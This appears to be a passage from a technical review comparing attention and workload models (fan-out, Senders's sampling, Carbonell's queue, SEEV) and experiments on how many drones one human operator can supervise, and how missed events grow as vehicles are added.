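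To rank the actions, the program had to estimate how each would affect the rest of the mission. The researchers had only a few recorded missions to learn from, so they made about 1,000 artificial ones by varying the operators' actions and simulating the consequences. They then trained a machine-learning model on the results. Crandall and colleagues had instead computed one fixed list of priorities per minute from their operators' average behavior. Barr and colleagues' program also accounted for how quickly the current operator had been working.

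Of the forty people who took part, some only supplied training data, and the rest did 20-minute missions both with and without the adviser. With it, they found 20 percent more targets (p = 0.04) and searched 26 percent more of the area (p = 0.002). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only an improvement as evidence, so the result for targets is fairly weak. Workload ratings hardly changed.

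Besides directing attention, the adviser suggested changes to the drones' search settings, which include how confident a drone must be before it reports a sighting. Operators changed these settings 2.25 times per mission without the adviser and 6.75 times with it, usually at its suggestion. Better settings may explain much of the improvement, so the experiment does not show how much people gain from advice about which drone to look at.

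Barr and colleagues took the approach that Crandall and colleagues had recommended, but cite neither them nor the work on fan-out. Their closest model was a 2017 adviser for ground robots. They asked participants how many drones they thought they could manage, and the average answer was 7.5 with the adviser and 6.8 without it. These figures are opinions, since no participant tried to manage more than six.

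### Where vehicles differ from dials

An operator's work on a vehicle affects how soon it will need help again, whereas reading a dial does not change what it shows. If the operator in the first example spends 15 seconds on each drone instead of 10 and plans a better route that lets the drone fly alone for 100 seconds instead of 50, the fan-out rises from 6 to 7.7. In Senders's formula, longer glances always mean a higher load, because the glance rate depends only on the signal.

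Getting back into a task also takes time. A pilot who returns to the altimeter knows at once what the needle means, but an operator who returns to a drone may have to remember where it was going and why. If this takes 5 seconds per visit in the first example, the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3. Xu and colleagues allowed 5 seconds for it whenever a pilot took manual control of a drone. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure it but could not, because their records of mouse movements showed when someone started working on an aircraft but not when they understood its situation. The extra 1.6 seconds in Crandall and colleagues' Auto mode is one of the few relevant measurements, but it is the difference between two ways of choosing a robot, so it leaves out any time people need in both.

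The fan-out equation also assumes that vehicles need help at different times. If a gust front or a radio failure affects all six drones in the example at once, the operator helps them one after another and the last one waits 50 seconds, even though the average load over an hour may be no higher than usual. When dials are correlated, reading one can save the operator a look at another, but knowing that six drones have the same problem saves no time if each one still needs its own command.

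An operator saves time if one command can go to all six drones. Two of the pilots in Xu and colleagues' study suggested grouping the drones, for example by the building they were inspecting. Perkins criticizes the older fan-out models for covering only one-to-one interaction, in which the operator deals with a single vehicle at a time. When an operator can command a group, adding a drone to it may add almost nothing to the operator's workload, and the limit depends more on how many groups the operator must track.

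## What the models predict about missed events as channels are added

An operator who handles eight drones instead of four has to look at each one less often or for less time. Adding up the loads gives the time the extra drones need, but not the number of events the operator will miss. In 1966, Senders and colleagues suggested a way to calculate misses, starting from the moments when two sources need attention at the same time.

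### Two demands at once

In the theory of Senders and colleagues, a source "demands" attention when the observer's uncertainty about it passes a critical level. If the observer is busy with another source, the demand has to wait. A demand only means that something may have happened, so not every wait leads to a missed event. They ignored this in 1969 when they treated simultaneous demand as failure.

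The 1966 calculation uses two distributions. One, d(t), describes the time from one demand to the next across all the sources. The other, o(t), describes how long an observation lasts. Senders and his colleagues give the probability of simultaneous demand as the overlap between them:

∫₀^∞ d(t) o(t) dt

This integral grows if demands come more often or observations take longer, as it should, but it is not a probability. Suppose observations last between 0 and 1 second and the gaps between demands last between 0 and 10 seconds, with all lengths equally likely. The integral is then 0.1 if time is in seconds and 0.0001 if it is in milliseconds. The quantity needed is the chance that the next demand comes before the current observation ends:

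∫₀^∞ D(t) o(t) dt

Here D(t) is the probability that the next demand comes within t seconds. In the example the answer is 5 percent, whatever the units.

Senders and colleagues add that observers lose nothing if the distributions of observation times and of gaps between demands do not overlap. That is true when every observation is shorter than every gap. The distributions also do not overlap when every observation is longer than every gap, but then a new demand arrives during every observation.

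They planned to take d(t) from the conditional sampling rules and calculate the queue length, but left this for a later report. They intended the theory for a fully loaded observer, and thought the underloaded case was harder to analyze and often less important in practice.

A simpler calculation, my own illustration and not a published result, shows how quickly conflicts become more likely as sources are added. Suppose each source independently needs attention 10 percent of the time. When one of N sources needs attention, the chance that at least one other does too is 1 − 0.9^(N−1).

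| Sources | Total load | Chance that a demand coincides with another | Share of all time with two or more demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| 6 | 60% | 41% | 11% |
| 11 | 110% | 65% | 30% |

The values in the last column are much lower because they include all the time when nothing needs attention. The third column is more relevant to misses because it covers only the moments when a source needs attention. With six sources, four in ten demands compete with another, even though the observer has 40 percent of the time to spare.

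The calculation assumes that a demand lasts the same amount of time whether or not the observer responds. In reality, an unanswered demand continues, so conflicts would be more common than the table shows. With 11 sources, the demands take more time than the observer has, so the backlog would keep growing.

### Similar channels and brief events

Senders and colleagues noted in 1969 that a good model of visual sampling would also give the probability of seeing a passing signal of any duration, which would measure the observer's reliability. The rest of this comparison applies that idea to one common problem. The numbers are illustrative calculations unless attributed to a named study.

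One observer watches N similar channels. Each glance takes 5 seconds, including the eye movement, and each event lasts 20 seconds. For simplicity, each glance counts as a single instant of sampling, so the observer takes four samples during an event. The observer misses the event if none of the four samples falls on the channel where it occurs.

An observer who checks N channels in a fixed order returns to each one every 5N seconds. With four channels that is every 20 seconds, just often enough to catch every event. With more than four, the observer misses a fraction 1 − 4/N of the events. An observer who picks each channel at random, with equal probability, misses a fraction (1 − 1/N)⁴. The last two columns assume the observer has only an 80 percent chance of noticing an event when looking at it.

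| Channels | Fixed rotation | Random choice | Rotation, 80% noticing | Random choice, 80% noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 32% | 20% | 41% |
| 8 | 50% | 59% | 60% | 66% |
| 16 | 75% | 77% | 80% | 81% |

The order of looking matters a great deal with four channels but hardly at all with 16. An observer who chooses channels at random wastes looks by returning to a channel before a new event has had time to start there. With 16 channels, such early returns seldom happen within 20 seconds, so both observers do about equally badly.

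If each channel has one event per hour, the observer using a rotation catches four events per hour whether there are four, eight or 16 channels. Each channel after the fourth adds one event and one miss per hour, so counting only the events caught would show no decline in performance.

The ratio of event length to glance length matters as much as the number of channels. Senders estimated that a glance at a dial takes 0.4 seconds, so an observer could check 50 dials in turn in 20 seconds. Even an observer who chose among 16 dials at random would miss only 4 percent of 20-second events. A limit on the number of dials is therefore a poor guide to how many video pictures one person can watch.

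Treating a glance as an instant makes the results somewhat pessimistic, because an event that starts in the middle of a glance counts as missed. If seeing any part of an event were enough, a person checking the channels in rotation would miss 38 percent of events with eight channels and 69 percent with 16.

The 80 percent chance of noticing raises the miss rate most where the observer had been missing the fewest events. With four channels in rotation, each event gets exactly one look, so any event the observer overlooks is missed. Random choice sometimes gives an event two or more looks, so its miss rate rises less. This assumes that each look is an independent chance to notice the event, but someone who overlooks a dull icon once may well overlook it again.

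The chance of noticing probably also depends on how often events happen. *Sustaining attention under monitoring conditions* (Rich, Lowe and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that people are more likely to miss rare targets or react to them slowly. If the chance of noticing fell to 50 percent, someone following the rotation would miss half the events with four channels and three-quarters with eight.

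### Which channels lose

When the channels are identical and events give no warning, most of the models reduce to either rotation or random choice. Conditional sampling becomes a rotation because every reading leads to the same wait. Carbonell's queue also becomes a rotation because the risk on every instrument grows at the same rate, so the one left unread longest is always read next. SEEV becomes random choice because it does not take the last look into account. The models differ more in how they predict misses will be distributed across channels that are not alike.

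| Model | With identical channels | Most misses when channels differ |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic sampling | Rotation | Slow-moving channels |
| Senders's random observer | Random choice | Slow-moving channels |
| Conditional sampling | Rotation | Channels last seen well within their limits |
| Carbonell's queue | Rotation | Channels with a low cost or a low estimated risk |
| Sheridan's priced looks | Rotation, or no looks at all | Channels whose information is worth less than a look |
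| SEEV | Random choice | Quiet, low-value or distant channels |
| N-SEEV | Random choice, with a cut-off | Dull, distant or unexpected events |

If events are equally common on every channel and the observer waits at least 20 seconds between looks at the same channel, each look catches the same number of events on average, so moving looks from one channel to another does not change the total number of misses. With eight channels, the observer misses half of the events.

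A conditional sampler might look every 20 seconds at each of two needles last seen near their limits. That uses half the looks and leaves one per minute for each of the other six channels. For a sudden event, such as a lost radio link, the miss rate is then zero on the first two channels and 67 percent on the rest, and the average is still 50 percent. Conditional sampling lowers the average only if the last reading helps predict where the next event will happen. It does for a needle that drifts to its limit, but much less so for a component that fails without warning.

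#### Costly and cheap channels

In Carbonell's model, the observer accepts more missed events on some channels in order to miss fewer on others. Suppose the penalty for a missed event is 9 points on four of the eight channels and 1 point on the other four. If the probability of trouble is small and grows steadily between looks, the observer waits nine times as long between looks at a low-penalty channel as at a high-penalty one. The observer checks each high-penalty channel every 22 seconds on average and each low-penalty channel every 200 seconds.

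| Way of looking | Missed on costly channels | Missed on cheap channels | Share of total cost lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rotation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Carbonell's priorities | 10% | 90% | 18% |
| Costly channels only | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The observer still misses half of the events, but the total loss is much smaller. Ignoring the less important channels would reduce it further. Under Carbonell's formula the observer eventually looks at every instrument, but a look every 200 seconds catches few events that last 20 seconds. Under Sheridan's rule the observer would stop looking at a channel whose information is not worth the time, which is sensible here if the estimated losses are right. If someone has underestimated the harm from a failure on a channel rated less important, nobody will be watching when it happens.

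#### The four drones again

SEEV predicts that operators divide their looks more evenly. The table shows the share of 20-second events the operator in the earlier SEEV example would miss on each drone if they chose a display every 5 seconds with the probabilities calculated there.

| Drone | Expectancy alone | Expectancy and value | With effort included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, landing at a depot | 13% | 18% | 16% |
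| B, filming an empty field in gusts | 24% | 41% | 51% |
| C, cruising over a town | 66% | 32% | 40% |
| D, searching a hillside | 41% | 41% | 63% |
| Average | 36% | 33% | 42% |

When the model includes only expectancy, the operator misses two-thirds of the events on drone C. Adding value halves that figure and moves misses to drone B, where they matter least. Adding effort then raises the miss rate on drone D to 63 percent. It also raises the average miss rate, because the operator keeps looking at drone A when one look would have been enough. An operator who checked the four drones in a fixed rotation would catch every event.

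These figures assume that the event does not attract the eyes. N-SEEV includes that attraction and gives the clearest published predictions of the effects of adding a display. In one simulation, Wickens and colleagues gave the pilot a display for landing very close to another aircraft on a parallel approach. The model predicted that a pilot flying alone would miss 58 percent of engine-failure indications.

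The model predicts that people are especially likely to miss a failure in equipment that has never failed before, because an analyst would give that failure an expectancy of zero. Even this prediction may understate the chance of a miss, since the model underestimated the effect of surprise. Wickens and colleagues suggest that people may respond nonlinearly to very low probabilities, as assumed in prospect theory, a model of decisions under risk. A drop in expectancy from "rare" to "never" would then matter more than an equal drop elsewhere on the scale.

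### A limit on load and a limit on misses

To catch every 20-second event, the observer has to spend 5 seconds out of every 20 on each channel, a load of 25 percent, so four channels fill the observer's time. In this case, an observer who checks the channels in rotation starts to miss events only when the load exceeds 100 percent. An observer who chooses channels at random already misses 6 percent of events with two channels (50 percent load) and 20 percent with three (75 percent load).

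The load sum is correct in both cases, but it only shows that a suitable schedule could exist. Senders and colleagues similarly point out that measuring workload by giving an operator a second task depends on loads adding linearly and on the operator being able to schedule the work so that the tasks do not interfere.

Sometimes no schedule can prevent misses, because the events themselves come at random. Suppose an alarm tells the operator about every event immediately, so nobody has to search for it. Each event takes 5 seconds to handle, and the operator must start within 20 seconds. Each channel has an event every 100 seconds on average, which is a load of 5 percent. Standard queueing formulas give the share of events that the operator reaches too late:

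| Channels | Load | Late, if the operator handles every event in order | Late, if the operator skips expired events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 13 | 65% | 3% | 1% |
| 15 | 75% | 9% | 2% |
| 18 | 90% | 41% | 6% |
| 19 | 95% | 64% | 8% |
| 20 | 100% | Nearly all, eventually | 10% |

A designer who allows any load below 100 percent would accept 19 channels. One who allows at most 1 percent of events to be late would stop at 11 channels, or 12 if the operator skips expired events. At 19 channels, the miss rate could be 8 percent or 64 percent depending on whether the operator skips expired events, which does not affect the load calculation.

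Estimates of fan-out often count only the time spent working on vehicles, which can make the gap much wider because a low load does not guarantee a low miss rate. If each of 16 drones has one event per hour and each event takes 5 seconds to handle, the work fills about 2 percent of the operator's time. Without alarms, an operator who looks at the drones in rotation for 5 seconds each would still miss 75 percent of the 20-second events, because the operator is nearly always looking at another drone when an event happens.

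A stricter load limit, such as the 70 percent ceiling mentioned earlier, leaves a margin for random bunching, but it doesn't determine the miss rate either, because that also depends on the deadline. At 70 percent load, the operator in the alarm example who handles everything in order would be late for 5 percent of events with a 20-second deadline and 40 percent with a 5-second deadline.

### Conditions that would change the predictions

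Alarms change the problem most, because an operator can hear one without looking at the right channel. The scanning figures then no longer apply, and missed events depend on the queue of alarms waiting to be checked. False alarms join the same queue. If half of all alarms are false and each alarm takes 5 seconds to check, ten channels create as much work as 20 channels with no false alarms.

In one of their 1964 experiments, Senders and colleagues replaced a continuous reading with one that showed only whether the signal was beyond its limit. One of the five students then gave that display much more attention and three gave it much less, so the average fell only slightly. The researchers thought that a signal visible from the corner of the eye would probably need fewer looks. However, the observer would no longer know how far beyond the limit the signal was.

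Even weak peripheral vision would considerably reduce the number of missed events. If the observer has a 10 percent chance of noticing an event during each glance at another channel, the miss rate with 16 channels in rotation falls from 75 to 49 percent. Models that treat every channel as invisible until the eyes reach it therefore overestimate misses for moving needles on a small screen, but may be about right for text on separate monitors.

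Grouping channels reduces missed events only if the observer can read a group faster than its channels one at a time. If one 5-second glance covers two drones, 16 drones become eight groups, and the observer misses 50 percent of events instead of 75 percent. If reading each pair takes 10 seconds, the miss rate returns to 75 percent.

The calculations also assume that events on different channels are unrelated. If a shared failure sets off alarms on eight drones at once and each needs 5 seconds of work, an operator with a 20-second deadline is late for the last three, even if the average load is low.

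If an event lasts until someone deals with it and has no deadline, adding channels delays its detection but doesn't cause it to be missed. With eight channels, an observer who checks them in rotation finds the event after 20 seconds on average and 40 seconds at most. If the observer chooses channels at random, the average is about 38 seconds and there is no maximum; 4 percent of events are still unnoticed after two minutes. If a lasting warning has a 30-second deadline, like the low-battery warning described earlier, an observer monitoring eight drones would miss 25 percent of warnings with rotation and 45 percent with random choice.

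## Experiments that added channels, screens or vehicles

To test predictions about missed events, an experimenter has to give people more channels to watch and count what they miss. Few studies of uncrewed vehicles do both. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), from ASSURE, a research center of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reviews about 100 papers on people who supervise several vehicles. The groups ranged from two to twenty vehicles, and none of the studies flew real vehicles on missions like those planned for actual operations. Many measured accuracy in some way, but the most common measures were people's own ratings of their workload, their trust in the automation and their *situation awareness* (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next). Very few counted damaged or lost aircraft.

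The experiments described here also used simulated vehicles, and only some of them counted misses or delays.

### More places to look or more events to handle

Ten drones will usually have about twice as many faults as five. If an operator with ten drones misses more faults, the cause may be the extra panels or the extra faults. Psychologists have long separated these effects. Conrad's 1951 study of people working with several dials, *Speed and Load Stress in a Sensori-Motor Skill*, distinguishes the speed at which signals arrive from the load of having more dials.

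The models also treat added sources and added events differently. If the observer scans the panels in rotation, an extra panel lengthens the time between looks at all the others, even if nothing ever happens on it. If the observer instead responds to a queue of alarms, an extra panel that never sounds an alarm makes no difference. An experiment that adds only vehicles therefore mainly tests the scanning models, while one that adds only events mainly tests the queue model.

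In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, every operator had four aircraft and only the number of events changed. In the busier session, a larger share of the waiting time arose because operators hadn't noticed that an aircraft needed attention. Extra work can therefore make lapses of attention account for more of the delay, even when there are no more aircraft to monitor.

#### A swarm with one missing drone

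Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, varied the number of drones and kept the number of events at one. They showed 34 people seven-second videos of simulated drones flying across a map as a flock. The drones came in four colors, and one drone vanished between two and four seconds into each video. Participants then reported its color and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Someone guessing would name the right color about a quarter of the time.

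The first 16 participants saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one video to the next. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16. Hunt and colleagues compared each result with baseline videos in which the number had not changed.

Adding or removing two or four drones had no consistent effect on accuracy. Adding eight lowered accuracy below the baseline, and removing eight raised it above. People rated their workload the same as the baseline or lower after small increases, and the same or higher after small decreases. These differences disappeared when the changes were large. Hunt and colleagues think that people start afresh after a large change, but still feel some of the earlier strain after a small decrease.

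Small additions therefore had little effect on misses, but large ones increased them. This result concerns sudden changes in swarm size, so it does not show how misses vary with swarm size itself. None of the scanning models in this report can predict the effect of a sudden change, because none includes the number of channels the person was watching a moment earlier.

The task also differs from watching separate panels because one glance at a flock can take in several drones. Small swarms may also be easy because, if a swarm of four has one drone of each color, the participant can see at the end which color is missing. In a swarm of 24, the participant may have to notice that there are five red drones where there were six. Hunt and colleagues point out that a computer could often report a real drone failure automatically.

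#### More directions to watch

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, kept the number of monitored vehicles at one but added places danger could come from. Eighteen people monitored a self-driving car surrounded by eight other vehicles, or a drone surrounded by 14 other drones at three heights. In both cases, participants had four camera views, and up to three of the surrounding vehicles converged on the monitored one at 15 meters per second.

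Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone. The scanning models would suggest this result, but the drone task also required people to judge height, so the number of positions may not be the cause. The published comparison uses only ratings, so it does not show whether people detected fewer of the converging drones. A vest that vibrated on the side of the danger improved the awareness ratings without raising workload, which fits the earlier point that a signal people can notice without looking changes the problem.

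### Five, ten and fifteen drones

The building-inspection study by Xu and colleagues raised the number of drones and the number of events together. Six experienced pilots each flew three seven-minute missions, with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, in varying orders. The number of GPS faults rose in proportion to the number of drones.

The researchers stopped each mission three times, hid the display and asked how many drones had stopped working automatically, why, and how many were likely to stop within the next minute. They also asked about progress on the buildings. The first row of the table repeats each fleet's load from the fan-out calculation.

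| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated load | 47% | 94% | 141% |
| Awareness of drone status (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (maximum 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness of the drones fell sharply as the number of drones rose from 5 to 10, and hardly changed beyond 10. Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining awareness, but nearly all of the loss in awareness happened within that range. One licensed pilot suggested a similar limit, calling five drones comfortable and ten "pushing it".

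If performance held up until pilots had no spare time, it should have dropped between 10 and 15 drones, when the calculated load passes 100 percent. It dropped earlier, which fits the idea that demands start to overlap well before that point. The flat scores from 10 to 15 drones are harder to interpret, because pilots with 15 drones left more to the autopilot and so probably never faced the calculated load of 141 percent. Scores also varied a lot between pilots, and there were only six, so the true curve could be a steady decline.

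These results also can't separate the effect of more drones from the effect of more faults. Two of the three stops came during a GPS fault, when a pilot with 15 drones had more stopped drones to count and explain. Fleet size also changed how hard the questions were. Scores for naming the buildings where drones were working rose from 0.65 to 0.80 as drones were added, but with 15 drones spread over five buildings, a pilot who named all five would often be right.

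The fall in points covered per drone may not reflect poor supervision either. Multiplying by the number of drones gives totals of about 198, 382 and 482 points. The site had only 532 points, so the largest fleet had few left to cover.

These are measures of awareness, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a pilot missed an event. A pilot might respond to every alarm and still be unable to say how many drones had stopped. One pilot described coping with larger fleets by "going through a checklist: 1-2-3, 1-2-3", which covered the spread of the drones, progress on the buildings, sounds and batteries. This resembles the fixed rotation in the earlier calculations, but the pilot rotated through kinds of information rather than individual drones.

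#### Delays and mission scores

Delays are a better guide to misses than awareness scores are. In the experiment by Donmez and colleagues, 74 participants operated a mixed team of simulated vehicles, and the vehicles lost more time to inattention when operators were busier. The main variable was the share of time the operator was busy, so the experiment supports the general point that adding a vehicle does more harm if it also adds work.

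In the search-and-rescue study by Crandall and Cummings, mission scores were highest with four to six robots and lower with eight. Each robot brought its own tasks, so the number of events again rose with the number of robots. The scanning models would not predict so abrupt a fall at eight, because adding channels to a rotation does not reduce the total number of events caught. The fall fits the models of task choice better, because people with eight robots chose badly which ones to use. The score also subtracts lost robots, so it can fall even if operators notice just as many events.

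### Predicting a miss from eye movements

The models described so far predict how often people miss events on average. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory and George Mason University have tried to predict individual misses early enough to prevent them. Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010) used eye movements to model an operator's situation awareness in *Single operator, multiple robots*. In *Dynamic Operator Overload*, Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues (2014) adapted the fan-out equation to predict, from moment to moment, whether an operator would fail to keep a drone out of danger.

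*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, describes a task in which five simulated drones fly in straight lines towards targets on a map with 18 circular hazards. Every four seconds one of the hazards jumps to a random position, so a safe route can become dangerous. The operator can then send the drone to another target or steer it around the hazard. Otherwise, the drone flies through the hazard and takes damage.

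When a drone reaches its target, the operator also has to find an object in a photograph. The operator cannot give commands on the map until the search is finished, but the other drones keep flying. Hazards cannot appear within about 50 pixels of a drone, and drones move at 5.2 pixels per second, so the operator usually has at least about ten seconds to respond.

#### Three predictors

The model uses three measurements, each based on a part of the fan-out equation:

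| Part of the fan-out equation | What the model measures |
|---|---|
| Neglect time | Time from when the drone's route first crosses a hazard to when the drone will reach it |
| Unnoticed wait | How long the operator takes to look at the objects involved |
| Queue wait | Number of fixations on objects that have nothing to do with the danger |

Every half second, the program combines the latest measurements into a probability that the drone will be damaged. If the probability passes a threshold, the hazard flashes blue.

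The eye tracker can distinguish an operator who has not looked at a problem from one who has looked but is busy elsewhere, which Cummings and Mitchell's mouse clicks cannot do. The approach resembles Carbonell's model, except that a computer monitors the risk and alerts the operator to it.

#### How well it worked

In the experiment by Breslow and colleagues, the cues halved the rate of damage compared with a version without them. The model also worked well on variants of the original task. The drop in damage shows that the cues were useful, but not how accurate the predictions were. For example, a program that flashed at every dangerous route would never fail to warn the operator, but many of its warnings would be unnecessary.

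Gartenberg and colleagues tested whether the cue had to be in the right place. Twenty-two students did two ten-minute sessions each. The flash appeared on the dangerous hazard for one group and, at about the same times, on a randomly chosen hazard for the other. The first group made fewer errors, so the benefit did not come only from reminding people to check the map. But the misplaced flashes may have done some harm by drawing people's eyes to the wrong part of the map.

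They also compared the gaze-based cue with a simpler one that flashed as soon as a route crossed a hazard, wherever the operator was looking. Because the simpler cue came earlier, it was easier to put off responding to it. It led to more errors of memory and planning, in which people looked at the danger, decided to do something else first and did not get back in time. The gaze-based cue left less time to notice it and led to more errors of perception, in which people never looked or looked too late to act.

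#### Limits of the method

The program can predict that an operator will miss an event only if the computer has detected that event. It can calculate that a route crosses a hazard, so it needs eye tracking only to judge whether the operator will deal with it. If a drone had a fault that the computer could not detect, such as something odd in its video, the program would not make a prediction.

Operators can also look at a problem and fail to handle it. The errors of memory and planning happened after the operator had looked at the problem, when a model based on gaze would be most likely to predict that the operator would handle it.

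Eye trackers are less reliable than mouse clicks. Gartenberg and colleagues excluded seven of their 29 students, three because the equipment did not record and four because the tracking was poor. A working control room could not accept warnings that failed for a quarter of its staff. The experiment measured misses directly, but it always used five drones, so it does not show how misses increase with fleet size.

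*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) assesses decision support driven by an eye tracker in a simulated drone system. The 2026 drone-highlighting study by Klößner and colleagues used predicted eye movements instead of the operator's real ones. This removes the need for an eye tracker, but the system cannot detect whether a particular operator has looked.

### Computer models of a delivery supervisor

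Delivery companies want one person to supervise far more drones than any of these experiments used. When ASSURE published its report in 2022, US rules prohibited one person from operating several drones at once, and the FAA wanted evidence on whether to relax those rules.

ASSURE had planned simulator experiments with people, but in September 2021 it replaced them with more computer modeling. One model represented a supervisor of up to 100 delivery drones, each flying independently. Another represented a supervisor of up to 11 drones that worked together to light fires along a ridge in difficult terrain. For the delivery case, the researchers described 38 kinds of unexpected event and 10 kinds of distraction.

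The results can suggest which conditions are worth testing, but they are not evidence about misses because the supervisor was simulated as well as the drones. ASSURE concluded that more questions needed answers before the FAA could write substantial rules.

#### Workload that grows slowly

Julie Adams, who led the ASSURE study, then tested real pilots with the drone delivery company Wing. The standard modeling tool, IMPRINT Pro, adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. In Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, the researchers replaced this with a curve that flattens out:

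w = a(1 + r ln n)

Here w is the workload of monitoring n drones, a is the workload of monitoring one, and r sets how fast workload grows. They argued that people can search a display of many items more efficiently than by checking one item at a time, and they set r to 0.5 based on earlier projects.

Increasing the number of drones from 29 to 76 would multiply the workload by 2.6 if every drone added the same amount, but by only 1.18 with the curve. The full model predicted an average workload of 78 with 29 drones and 92 with 76 drones, on a scale where 60 marks overload.

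### Wing's pilots with 76 drones

Six Wing pilots took part at a company training site, using Wing's own control display. The deliveries were simulated, but the traffic display showed real aircraft over the Dallas–Fort Worth area. Each pilot did two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first, they had about 30 drones in the air, flying from either 10 or 24 launch sites. In the second, they had an average of 76 drones in the air.

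The number of events was the same each time. A crewed aircraft came close to the delivery area, then two more did, and finally the weather became too bad to fly. The pilot was supposed to watch the aircraft without taking action, then pause deliveries after the weather changed. Adams and colleagues estimated workload from sensor data such as heart rate, breathing, eye movements and voice. They also asked 18 questions per session to measure awareness.

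| | 27 drones, 10 sites | 31 drones, 24 sites | 76 drones, 24 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Session | First | First | Second |
| Workload from sensors (0 to 100) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload from pilots' ratings (0 to 100) | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Workload stayed about the same as the number of drones increased. The researchers' model predicted a slight increase, and its predictions were more than twice as high as the sensor estimates. Awareness also stayed about the same or improved slightly with more drones. Adams and colleagues say that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that adding drones harms a pilot's performance.

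#### The weather change

The overall awareness score does not show how pilots responded to the one event that required action, a new weather report that replaced the old text on the screen without an alarm. Two of the questions were asked a little over two minutes and almost six minutes after the change, and an answer counted as correct only if the pilot had already paused deliveries.

In the first session, four of the six pilots got the earlier question wrong, and three got the later one wrong. In the second session, one pilot was wrong each time. Adams and colleagues think the pilots probably hadn't noticed the new report. So with about 30 drones, half the pilots seem to have left deliveries running for almost six minutes in bad weather, while their average workload was a comfortable 28 or 29. A flat workload score is therefore poor evidence that people are noticing events.

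The improvement with 76 drones probably comes from practice. The session with 76 drones always came second, after the pilots had met a weather change late in the first. Most had also heard roughly when to expect a new report. If the extra drones did make pilots slower to notice the change, this learning could have hidden it.

SEEV predicts that pilots will neglect a channel like the weather display, because it rarely changes and nothing on it stands out. Pilots looked at the weather display for about two minutes of the first session. They spent more than half of their looking time on the traffic display.

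#### Why more drones added so little

With 76 drones, the pilots looked at the display of their own drones for about ten minutes of the session, compared with eleven minutes with fewer drones. The time per drone fell from roughly 24 seconds to 8. In the scanning models, such a drop would mean more missed events on each drone. The drop did not matter here because the drones flew, avoided problems and landed without help, and the pilot's main decision was whether to pause all of them together.

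The pilots' channels, as this report uses the term, were therefore the traffic, the weather and the state of the system as a whole, and adding drones did not add any. When a crewed aircraft appeared in a part of the traffic display that pilots normally ignored, they looked there about three times as often as before. The load calculation also predicts no change as drones are added under these conditions, since a drone that never needs individual attention takes none of the pilot's time.

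The study had only six pilots, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The number of drones in the second session also varied, averaging about 90 in one week of testing and 62 in the other, and the researchers could not find out why. Above all, none of the planned events was a fault on a single drone that only the pilot could notice, so the evaluation does not show how many such faults a pilot with 76 drones would miss. It does support large numbers of drones per pilot where the automation deals with each drone's problems.
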